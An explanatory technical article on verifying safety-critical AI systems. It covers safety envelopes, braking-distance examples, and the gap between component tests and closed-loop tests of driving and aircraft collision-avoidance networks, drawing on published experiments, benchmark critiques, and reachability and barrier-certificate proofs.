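# System-level verification of safety envelopes and robustness in safety-critical AI systems

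## The system, its safety envelope and the assumptions behind a guarantee

System-level verification checks whether a complete machine with an artificial-intelligence (AI) component stays within safe limits while it operates. Engineers apply it to cars, aircraft, trains, ships, robots and medical devices, where a wrong action can injure or kill. In a system-level test, they run the AI model inside the machine or a simulation of it and score what the whole machine does. In the more familiar component test (also called an offline, open-loop or model-level test), developers give a trained model a fixed collection of inputs, such as photographs of road signs, and count the wrong answers.

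The two kinds of test can disagree because a system's actions affect its later inputs. In a test set, a wrong answer about one photograph has no effect on the next. On a road, a wrong distance estimate changes the car's speed, which changes its position and therefore the next camera image. Small errors can build up this way, though the rest of the system can also absorb large ones. The online textbook chapter *Safety* calls safety "fundamentally a system property". Software can cause harm only when it drives an actuator or when a person acts on its output, such as a physician following an unsafe radiation plan.

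### The closed loop

A closed loop is a cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts, and its action changes what it senses next. The system's state at any moment is a list of numbers sufficient to predict what happens next if the later commands and disturbances are known. For a car approaching an obstacle, the gap and the speed are nearly enough. Sensors measure the state with some error and delay. The AI component turns the measurements into an estimate ("obstacle at 30 m") or directly into a command, and a controller converts either one into brake pressure or a steering angle. The state then changes according to the physical dynamics and the environment, which includes the road surface, the wind and other people's behaviour.

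*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses a loop in which neural networks issue the commands. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, an early prototype took in seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. One of 45 small networks then issued one of five advisories, which were to do nothing or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Each advisory influenced the next by helping to change the geometry of the encounter and by affecting which network ran.

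### The safety envelope and the operational design domain

The safety envelope is the set of states the system must stay within, together with the operating conditions. Bak and Tran instead defined the unsafe states, as those in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no time left before they lose vertical separation. Their operating conditions, stated separately, were a distance of up to 60,760 feet, a speed of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft, and a speed of up to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder.

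An envelope that excludes only the collision itself is of limited use to a controller. A car 5 m from a wall and moving toward it at 15 m/s has not yet collided, but it cannot brake in time. Engineers therefore usually also exclude the states from which harm is already unavoidable.

The operational design domain, by contrast, is the set of operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". This definition comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The manufacturer sets the boundaries. The vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light level and lane markings, and must come to a stable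 stop when it reaches a boundary.

The operational design domain describes the conditions around the car, and the safety envelope describes the car's situation within them. A car on a dry street at noon, doing 15 m/s with a stopped lorry 10 m ahead, is well inside its domain and outside any sensible envelope. A car parked in a blizzard is probably outside its domain and in no danger of hitting anything. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing*, however, applies the phrase to tests at the edges of the domain, such as in extreme weather or poor light. A system can pass such tests and still leave its safe set of states on a clear day in the middle of the domain.

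The right safety envelope depends on the operating conditions, since a car needs more room on a wet road. It is therefore important to know which conditions apply, but the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points to a difficulty in checking them. A car designed only for motorways in daylight and good weather may use satellite positioning and a camera to check that it is in its domain. If the camera software misjudges the fog, both the check and the driving fail.

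### A worked example: braking for an obstacle

A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take effect half a second after the controller orders an emergency stop, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². During the delay it covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m. Braking from speed v at rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b), here 225/12 = 18.75 m, so the car needs 26.25 m in all to stop.

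The same formula gives an envelope for every speed v. Before the stop begins, the car is inside the envelope if the gap d satisfies d ≥ 0.5v + v²/12. At 10 m/s, the required gap falls to about 13.3 m.

This envelope has a useful property. A set of states is invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it for all later time. To see that the braking envelope qualifies, let r be the part of the delay that has still to run, and define the margin

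h = d − v·r − v²/(2b).

The car is inside the envelope when h is zero or more. As it drives towards the obstacle at steady speed, h shrinks, and the controller orders a stop at the latest when h reaches zero. During the delay before the brakes take effect, the gap closes by v metres every second, but the distance reserved for the delay, initially v·r, shrinks at the same rate, so h does not change. During braking, the speed falls by b every second, so the distance reserved for braking shrinks as fast as the gap closes, and h stays constant until the car stops. If h was zero when the controller ordered the stop, the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle.

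The invariant-set argument needs no simulation and holds for unlimited time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, explains the advantage over many verification tools, which compute the reachable set step by step. This set contains all states the system can reach from given starting states under given perturbations. Approximation errors compound with each step, so the result holds only for a limited period. An invariant set is easy to find for a car whose braking follows a formula, but much harder when the system includes a neural network.

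A perturbation is a departure from nominal conditions, and a modelling assumption is a checkable condition that must hold for a result about a model to apply to the real system. On a wet road, for example, the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², so the braking distance grows to 225/8 = 28.1 m and the total to 35.6 m. If the controller still waits until the gap is 26.25 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s. Each metre of braking now reduces the margin calculated by the formula by a third of a metre.

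In the last case the road is dry again, but the range sensor overestimates distance by 10%. It shows 26.25 m when the true gap is 26.25/1.1, or 23.9 m. The car travels 7.5 m during the delay, which leaves 16.4 m for braking. It reaches the obstacle at about 5.35 m/s, or 19 km/h.

| Case | Envelope at 15 m/s | Perturbation | Assumption at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, accurate sensor | True gap of at least 26.25 m | None | Braking of at least 6 m/s², delay of at most 0.5 s, accurate range, stationary obstacle: all hold | Car stops in time |
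| Wet road | True gap of at least 35.6 m | Braking falls to 4 m/s² | Braking of at least 6 m/s²: fails | Impact at 8.7 m/s if the stop begins at 26.25 m; no impact if it begins at 35.6 m |
| Dry road, faulty range | True gap of at least 26.25 m | Sensor reads 10% too far | Range reading never exceeds the true gap: fails | Stop begins at 23.9 m; impact at about 5.35 m/s |

A designer can cover both perturbations at once by having the system order the stop when the sensor shows 39.2 m, which is 35.6 m plus 10%. On most days, the car will then brake sooner than it needs to.

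### Local robustness and system-level robustness

Much of the research on the reliability of neural networks concerns local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. A model f is locally robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within a chosen distance ε of x. For example, a slightly blurred or tilted photograph of a stop sign should still produce the answer "stop sign". *Safety* notes two limits of local robustness. No useful classifier is robust everywhere, because inputs just on either side of a boundary between categories get different answers. Somebody also has to choose the distance measure, which determines which changes count as small.

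System-level robustness is the property that the whole system still meets its safety requirement under every perturbation in a stated set. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural-network controllers, gives the ingredients of a formal version: a set of starting states, the equations of motion, the controller, a set of admissible perturbations, a time step, a number of steps, and the unsafe states at each step. If x is the state, u(x) the network's command and w the perturbation, the system moves by a rule of the form

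next state = F(x, u(x), w).

The system is robust over the chosen period if no combination of a starting state in the set and a permitted sequence of perturbations leads to an unsafe state. Any combination that does is a counterexample. The network's output may change a great deal, as long as every resulting trajectory is safe.

A system can therefore have local robustness without system-level robustness. Suppose the faulty range reading in the braking example comes from a neural network that overestimates every distance by 10%. At a true gap of 25 m, its estimate is 27.5 m and the controller does not brake. Slightly blurring or darkening the image barely changes the estimate, so the decision not to brake passes the local robustness test, even though the car hits the obstacle. The test compares the network's output with its output on neighbouring inputs, not with the true distance.

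The ACAS Xu prototype is a less artificial example of the gap between input stability and safety. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, pilots or autopilots that follow every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found near mid-air collisions. In one, the intruder approached from behind, and the system commanded the other aircraft, which was already moving clear, to turn back into the intruder's path. Because the sensors had no error, stability against small input errors could not have prevented this.

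Another of Bak and Tran's collisions shows why the choice of distance measure matters. A few seconds before impact, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the bearing to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Those two bearings are the same direction but sit at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A local test that measured distance between the raw numbers would have treated the two situations as far apart and never compared them.

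A system can also be robust when one of its components is not. Suppose an obstacle detector fails the local test because a minor change in lighting can make it miss the obstacle in a given frame. The designer, however, sets the emergency stop to begin at a measured gap of 30 m instead of 26.25 m, and programs the controller to keep braking after a single detection, even if later frames show no obstacle. At 20 frames per second and 15 m/s, the car moves 0.75 m between frames, so the detector can miss the obstacle in four consecutive frames after the car comes within 30 m and the stop will still begin in time. If the other assumptions of the dry-road case hold, the system is robust to every pattern of misses with no run longer than four frames. It will also brake for some obstacles that do not exist, which is a hazard to anyone following closely. An envelope that covers only the gap ahead does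 not include that hazard.

This second pattern is older than AI. *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson of a tank of flammable gas whose walls may burst. Thicker walls make a burst less likely, but they also let the pressure build higher, which makes any explosion more violent. A relief valve makes the tank safer even with thin walls. The chapter advises treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system accordingly.

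### From a guarantee about a model to a guarantee about a machine

The braking calculation proves that a car with a 0.5 s delay and 6 m/s² brakes needs 26.25 m to stop. The proof is still valid when the road is wet, but it no longer applies to the car, because the car can't brake at 6 m/s² on that surface.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the relationship exactly, as part of a survey of assumptions in 104 research papers. They call a result about a model an abstract guarantee, written Ĝ. It concerns a model m together with the materials x that engineers used at design time, such as training data and calibration logs. They call a claim about the deployed machine an operational guarantee, G. It concerns a real system w in the environment e that it actually meets. An assumption A is a condition on all four. Their rule is

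(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G).

A proof about the model carries over to the machine if the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer gives a reason for confidence in the machine, though the machine may still be safe. For example, a car with a faulty sensor may meet an obstacle at low speed and stop well short of it.

Li and colleagues also require that an assumption could be true and could be shown to be false. Their survey excludes statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could contradict them. "The brakes achieve at least 6 m/s²" meets the requirement, since an engineer can test it on a wet track. So does one of their own examples, the assumption that the data a system receives in use follow the same distribution as its training and calibration data. Statistical tests can detect a departure from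 that distribution, though usually only after the system has processed a number of unfamiliar cases.

The numbers in such assumptions often come from regulators. For most fully automated vehicles facing a sudden cut-in, the European Commission assumes braking of 6 m/s², 0.1 s to begin emergency braking and 0.3 s to build up full force. With those values, the car in the example would need about 22.5 m instead of 26.25 m. For vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, the Commission assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in, presumably because harder braking would throw people over, and the distance rises to about 49 m. A manufacturer that uses other values must document its assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. As adopted in 2022, the regulation also requires vehicles to meet the resulting thresholds in all environmental conditions, which a vehicle that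 manages only 4 m/s² in the wet could not do by braking alone.

Assumptions about other road users matter just as much. According to *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation from the engineering standards body IEEE, Germany's rules let designers assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². Suppose the obstacle in the example is instead a car ahead, also travelling at 15 m/s. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it covers 11.25 m before it stops, so the following car needs a gap of only 15 m. If it hits the back of a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly. The following car then collides with it despite keeping to its envelope, because the assumption about the leading car's braking no longer holds.

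IEEE 2846, the standard that the presentation describes, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must consider. IEEE's Working Group for ADS Behavioral Safety, which wrote the standard, states that it does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A car could therefore comply fully with the standard and still have the 10% range error.

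### Worst-case and probabilistic uncertainty

There are two common ways to describe what may go wrong. A worst-case description specifies a set of perturbations, and the system must be safe under all of them. For example, if the sensor reads at most 10% too far, the car stays safe on a dry road by ordering the stop at a reading of 28.9 m. The guarantee does not cover how likely an 11% error is, or what the car would do if one occurred.

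A probabilistic description assigns probabilities to the perturbations. Suppose the sensor overestimates the distance by more than 10% on one approach in 10,000. With the same 28.9 m setting, the chance of a collision from this cause is at most 1 in 10,000 per approach. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such collision over 1,000 approaches is at most about 10%. Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a dirty lens or fog spoils many readings together.

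Li and colleagues found that researchers often express random uncertainty through fixed bounds, which leaves the remaining risk unclear. They recommend a statement in two layers:

Pr over data [ Pr over trajectories [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over the machine's trajectories in use, and α is the share of them allowed to fail. The outer probability is over the trials that engineers use to estimate sensor error. Because the number of trials is finite, an unlucky set can make the sensor look better than it is, and δ limits the chance of being misled in this way. A single figure such as "99.9% safe" is ambiguous because it could refer to either risk.

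### Verification and validation

The National Academies distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is fit for its safety purpose.

Suppose a specification requires the car to stop for a stationary obstacle on a road where the brakes achieve 6 m/s². An engineer verifies the car against this specification by showing that the software orders the stop at 26.25 m and that the car then halts in time. If customers will drive the car through wet winters, the specification is wrong. Further checking against it will not reveal the mistake, so validation has to find it with measurements on real roads. The faulty range sensor is a different kind of failure if the specification calls for accurate readings, because the requirement is sound but the car does not meet it. Verification of the finished car should catch this error,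 although verification of a model with a perfect sensor will not. Developers need evidence from both verification and validation for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

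## Experiments that compare tests of the model with tests of the whole system

Researchers put the same network through component tests and system-level tests to see how far the results agree. Most of these experiments use driving networks, and the results have disagreed in both directions. Networks with small errors have steered cars out of their lanes, and cars whose detectors often missed a stop sign have still stopped for it.

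### Small errors that add up

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) tested three networks that turn images from a forward-facing camera into steering angles. The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public Udacity competition. The researchers generated 90 scenarios in a commercial driving simulator, chosen so that every pair of settings for road, weather, vehicle and surroundings occurred at least once. For the component test, they gave each network a fixed series of simulated images and averaged the difference between its steering angle and the correct one. For the system-level test, they let the network steer the simulated car and recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane.

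The component test measured steering error as an angle and the system-level test measured distance from the lane centre, so each needed its own pass mark. In the system-level test, the car passed if it stayed within about 1 m of the lane centre. For the component test, the researchers set the limit at 2.5 degrees, the steering error they calculated would take a car 1 m off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The figure fits a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, which would cover 22.5 m in that time and end up about 1 m to the side. The conversion is rough, because a constant steering error would keep turning the car.

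| Network | Passed both tests | Failed only the system-level test | Failed only the component test | Failed both tests | Share in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

The steering model Autumn passed the component test in 53 scenarios, but in 40 of them the car it steered left the safe part of the lane. In one scenario where the tests disagreed, the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

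A car travelling at 15 m/s and pointing half a degree off course drifts sideways at 0.13 m/s, so after eight seconds it is about 1 m out of place. Errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel on the road, but they can have the same average size as errors that all point left, because that average leaves out direction and order. Whether a network corrects the drift depends on how it responds to images taken from off-centre positions, and a component test built from well-centred driving contains few of those.

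A network failed the component test but passed the system-level one in only two of the 270 comparisons. In those two, the average steering errors were 2.6 and 2.7 degrees, just over the limit, and the car's greatest deviation was just under the limit for deviation. The road was short in both scenarios, and Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that the car would have drifted too far on a longer one.

These counts need careful interpretation because the cars failed most scenarios whatever the component test had found. Across the three networks, 83% of the system-level tests ended in failure. The rate was 97% after a failed component test and 77% after a passed one, so failing the component test strongly predicted system failure, but passing it gave little assurance of success. Part of the disagreement may also arise because the component test measures average error, while the system-level result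 depends on the worst moment. One brief, large steering error hardly changes the average but can still put a car over the line. The researchers report that halving the permitted steering error would change the counts but not the conclusion.

A single simulated drive could take up to half an hour, so they also searched for rules, based on features such as road shape and weather, to predict when testing the model alone would be enough. The best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right 71% of the time, which is too seldom to justify skipping the system-level test.

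Both tests used simulated images, so Ul Haq and colleagues first checked whether the networks respond to these as they do to real ones. They matched 92 simulated sequences to stretches of a recorded drive with similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on the two kinds of image differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, the figure was only 66%, and in the remaining pairs Chauffeur always did worse on the simulated images. The 2.5-degree tolerance is generous, because it is as large as the pass mark. The check also covers only images. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) investigates whether a simulated car moves like a physical one.

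Errors accumulate in the same way outside driving. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes 14 networks that stand in for part of a physics simulation. Two of them, trained the same way, had errors that differed by about 3% on a fixed test set, but when coupled to the simulation, one lasted 56 steps and the other 397.

### Large errors that the system absorbs

Other researchers have tried to produce large component errors on purpose. An attacker can hide a stop sign from an object detector by sticking a printed pattern on it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether a car would then drive past the sign. They took five published pairings of attack and detector, printed full-size signs and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. For each stretch of road, they measured how often the detector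 found the sign. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software, and drove it ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The most successful attack made one detector, the older YOLO v2, miss the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over the distances. Yet the car never crossed the stop line with any of the five pairings.

One reason is tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next so that the system keeps an object on record when the detector briefly misses it. With the settings of Baidu's Apollo driving system, the tracker registers an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. Another detector, YOLO v3, still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m. If misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in any given six consecutive frames is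 less than one in a million.

The other reason is that the car needs about 15 m to stop from 30 mph, by the same formula and 6 m/s² deceleration as in the braking example. Missing the sign at 40 m does no harm if the tracker registers it before the car comes within 15 m. The attacks worked best at long range, where the car still had time to detect the sign and stop.

The 71.2% figure overstates the attack's effect. YOLO v2 could not detect an unaltered sign beyond 20 m, and on the same average it missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points. The newer YOLO v5 is a better example of absorption. The attack raised its miss rate from 26% to 41%, mostly beyond 25 m, and the car still stopped.

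The method also favoured the tracker because the simulation dropped each detection independently. On a real road, misses can come in long runs, which make a tracker much more likely to lose the sign.

How much detection error a car can tolerate also depends on how hard it brakes. In a further test at 35 mph, Wang, Luo and colleagues kept the detector and the altered sign the same and varied the rest of the system. The car always stopped in time when it braked at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m, and at 30 to 35 m the detector found the altered sign in only 4% of frames.

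In the same system, an existing attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide its wearer from detectors still led to collisions with the simulated pedestrian in 60% to 100% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the detector. Attacks designed with the whole system in mind did cause stop-sign violations.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory even longer, until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed whenever a detection could otherwise be stored. But a false detection can persist in the same way.

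### Component scores as proxies

System-level tests are slow and expensive, so developers would like a component score that predicts the results of those tests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for one by collecting published results for driving methods that other researchers had put through both component and system-level tests (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*).

The older kind of component score is trajectory error, the average distance between the path a model plans and the path a human driver took. Deviations of the same size count equally, so half a metre towards an empty lane adds as much error as half a metre towards a lorry.

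The newer kind comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The model receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along the plan among the recorded traffic, and the benchmark calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time margin before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero however smooth it is. NAVSIM is still a component test, because it never feeds the results of the model's plan back to the model.

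Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured the system-level results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

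Across seven methods, the researchers reported a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43) between trajectory error and the driving score, which is indistinguishable from no relationship, but the seven pairs of values they print give about −0.14. Across eight methods tested under a different version of the Bench2Drive rules, they found a rank correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.002) between the NAVSIM score and the driving score.

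Because the comparison covers only eight methods, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.90 is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.98 by the usual approximation. A single model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and two pairs of neighbours in the ranking differ by less than that. The methods also differ in sensors, training data and network size, so the result does not show whether improving one model's NAVSIM score will also improve its driving.

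A more basic problem is that the driving score mixes safety with progress. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route scores 60, whereas one that stops safely halfway scores 50. Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlated most strongly with the driving score (0.83). Collision avoidance correlated much less strongly (0.45), partly because all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, road-keeping and time margin but came fifth in the driving score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this largely to penalties for slow driving, but that explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the version of the rules used for these eight scores counts slow driving separately.

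Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) found stronger support for proxies in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, which compared 83 planning programs. Their test, now the second version of NAVSIM, adds a check on recovery. The model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded moment, then plans again from several artificial views, rendered in advance from positions the car might have reached by then. The views nearest the end of the first plan count most. The score's correlation with closed-loop results was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single plan and almost zero for trajectory error. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, had already found that its score tracked closed-loop results better than an older component score.

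A developer with dozens of candidate networks can reasonably use such a score to decide which ones to simulate first. The comparison of 83 programs is less informative about complete cars, because the closed-loop simulator gave the programs the true positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, so perception errors could not build up. Each run also lasted only eight seconds.

### High scores and failed turns

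A score can rank models roughly correctly without showing that the best one is good enough. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on one of the most ordinary driving manoeuvres, the right-angle turn at a junction. It used 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct their scenes from recordings of real drives.

Four of the tested models scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, close to the human driver's 94.5. In recorded moments when the human driver was turning, 86% to 95% of these models' plans succeeded. When the same models drove the simulated car, they completed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns.

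The recorded moments were easier partly because the car was already turning at the start of about half of them, so a model only had to continue the motion. They also always began from a position a human driver had reached. One model's plan strayed more than 1 m from the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when it started from the human driver's position inside a junction, and in 12% when it had driven there itself.

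The researchers then intervened directly, which gives better evidence about causes than a correlation can. In turns that three models normally passed, they rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. Rotating it in the more harmful direction made the models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Rotating it the other way caused no failures, and moving it 5 cm sideways caused one in 176 runs. In turns that the models had failed, the researchers corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically 1 or 2 degrees. The models then passed 36 of 71 turns, compared with only three when the plans were rotated by the same amount in a random direction.

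On straight roads, the models mostly steered back after drifting. In one simulator, four of the models, including one trained by the researchers, completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of turns. A heading error of the same size can therefore be harmless on a straight stretch but cause a failure in a turn, and a score averaged over both will not show the difference.

Training a model on its own mistakes improved its driving. The researchers let their model drive in one of the simulators, labelled the positions it reached with a path back to the human driver's line, and trained it on these examples. Together with earlier training on recorded drives, this raised the share of turns it passed from 19% to 76% in that simulator, and from 11% to 56% in another where it had not trained. Without the examples from its own driving, its pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower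 in each of the three simulators.

### Faults in the system-level tests

A system-level score depends on the controller, the route information and the scoring rules as well as on the AI model. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a program that adjusts the planned path before it reaches the controller. The program raised the closed-loop score of every model tested, without retraining any of them.

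The developers in that case added the help deliberately, but *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller gives help that users may not know about. The controller calculates one steering angle from the model's planned path and another that points towards the next target on the route. It uses the second angle whenever it is smaller than the first or the car is far off its path. In some scenarios, the second angle replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames.

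The researchers switched this feature off for two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, on a ten-route subset of the benchmark. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and the share of routes it completed without an offence fell from 30% to zero. VAD's driving score hardly changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A trivial program that ignored all sensors and drove towards the route target at 5 m/s scored 48.57 under the standard rules, nearly as much as either model.

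If a production car had the same controller and an equally accurate route, the original score would fairly describe that car, but it would still be wrong to credit the network with the steering. The route may also be less accurate elsewhere. In one of the simulators Gao and colleagues used, it lies metres from the lane at corners.

UniAD is also one of the eight methods used to calculate the 0.90 correlation. It already had the lowest driving score of the eight, so an even lower score would not change the ranking. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined only one of the other seven, SparseDriveV2, which does not use the standard controller.

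Bench2Drive scores comfort by dividing each drive into one-second segments and counting those without harsh acceleration or turning, so a stationary car passes every segment. The software also had errors, such as comparing turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made moving cars fail nearly always. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD stood still for nearly half the time and had the two best comfort scores and the two worst driving scores. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance travelled, the correlation fell to 0.06.

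Gao and colleagues found similar problems in HUGSIM, one of their three simulators. A replay of the human drive scored 0.88 in scenarios without added traffic but only 0.15 in scenarios with it, because a replay cannot avoid the added cars. Two models both scored 0.46 overall, although one completed 51% of its turns and the other 68%. In a second simulator, changing only the controller halved the number of turns that the researchers' own model passed. The researchers recommend that benchmarks report the success rate for each manoeuvre alongside the overall score.

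## Mathematical proof that a system stays inside its envelope

A mathematical proof covers every starting state and every perturbation in a stated set, even an infinite one, whereas thousands of simulated runs can miss a failure. Researchers construct such proofs in three main ways. Forward reachability follows the permitted starting states forward in time, and backward reachability traces unsafe states back to the states that could lead to them. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that, if it meets certain conditions, shows that the system cannot reach an unsafe state, without calculating trajectories. The proofs described here apply to systems whose controller receives the state directly, sometimes with a bounded error. Systems that infer their state from camera images need additional methods.

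### Forward reachability

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) applies forward reachability to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for encounters between two aircraft at the same altitude. There are infinitely many such encounters, so the researchers grouped them into boxes. A box gives a range for each number in the state, such as the intruder's position and heading, together with the advisory in force. For each box and each second of flight, their program takes four steps:

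1. From the equations of motion, it calculates a box containing every state the aircraft could pass through during that second, and a tighter box for the end of the second.
2. It checks whether the first of these boxes touches the collision zone, a circle with a radius of 500 feet.
3. It passes the range of inputs through the neural network, layer by layer, to get a range for each advisory's score. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the program keeps every advisory whose score could be the lowest.
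4. It starts a new branch for each of those advisories and repeats the process for the next second.

If no box touches the collision zone before the encounter ends, none of the encounters in the starting box can lead to a collision.

If every box allowed all five advisories, 20 seconds of flight would produce 5²⁰ boxes, or about 95 trillion. Clavière and colleagues therefore merged the closest boxes with the same advisory whenever there were more than five.

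### Over-approximation

The boxes usually contain some states that the aircraft cannot reach. A set that contains the whole reachable set, and possibly more, is called an over-approximation. If it contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set, so the proof is valid. If it does contain an unsafe state, the system may still be safe, because the aircraft may be unable to reach that state.

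The braking car shows how this happens. Suppose the car has just begun to brake at 6 m/s², its speed is somewhere between 10 and 15 m/s, and its gap is exactly one metre longer than the distance it needs to stop. The gap is then 9.3 m at 10 m/s and 19.75 m at 15 m/s. The smallest box that contains all these states also contains the state with a speed of 15 m/s and a gap of only 9.3 m. A car in that state would crash, so the proof fails even though the real car always stops in time.

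Smaller boxes solve the problem. If the verifier divides the speeds into 13 equal ranges and gives each its own box, the system stops in time even from the worst corner of every box. This takes more computing, and the amount rises steeply with the number of state variables. For example, halving a box along each of six variables produces 64 boxes.

The error also tends to grow with the time horizon, which is the period the proof covers. Each step starts from the previous step's box, including its unreachable states, and adds more unreachable states. If each step made the box 10% wider than it should be, the box would be 2.6 times its correct width after 10 steps and 117 times after 50. A wider box also covers more situations in which the network might choose a different command, which creates more branches.

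A forward calculation can prove safety without a time limit if the set of reachable states stops changing, which does not always happen. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the state space into fixed cells and calculated which cells an encounter could reach each second. In a system that orders climbs and descents, the set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the aircraft could first lose horizontal separation. This set was invariant, meaning that another step would have produced the same cells. None of them was a collision, so the proof holds for all later time.

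### Backward reachability

A backward calculation starts from the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that could have led to them. Suppose the car hits the obstacle at speed w while braking at 6 m/s². One second earlier, its speed was w + 6 and its gap to the obstacle was w + 3. Two seconds earlier, its speed was w + 12 and its gap was 2w + 12. Continuing back in time for every impact speed gives all the states from which full braking comes too late, which are exactly the states outside the braking envelope.

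Working backward has the advantage of considering only histories that end in an accident. If one of them leads back to a permitted starting state, it is a counterexample, and if none does, the system is safe. The difficulty is determining, at each step back, in which earlier states the controller would have given the command that leads to the accident.

### A barrier certificate for the braking car

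A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that meets three conditions:

- h is zero or more in every starting state
- h is negative in every unsafe state
- whenever h equals zero, it is not decreasing.

Under mild technical conditions, h can then never become negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For the car, the margin from the braking example is a suitable function. Once the brakes have taken effect, it is the gap minus the braking distance:

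h = d − v²/(2b).

Under full braking, as before, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant:

dh/dt = −v + v = 0.

In a collision, d is zero and v is positive, so h is negative. A car that starts braking when h is zero or more therefore never hits the obstacle.

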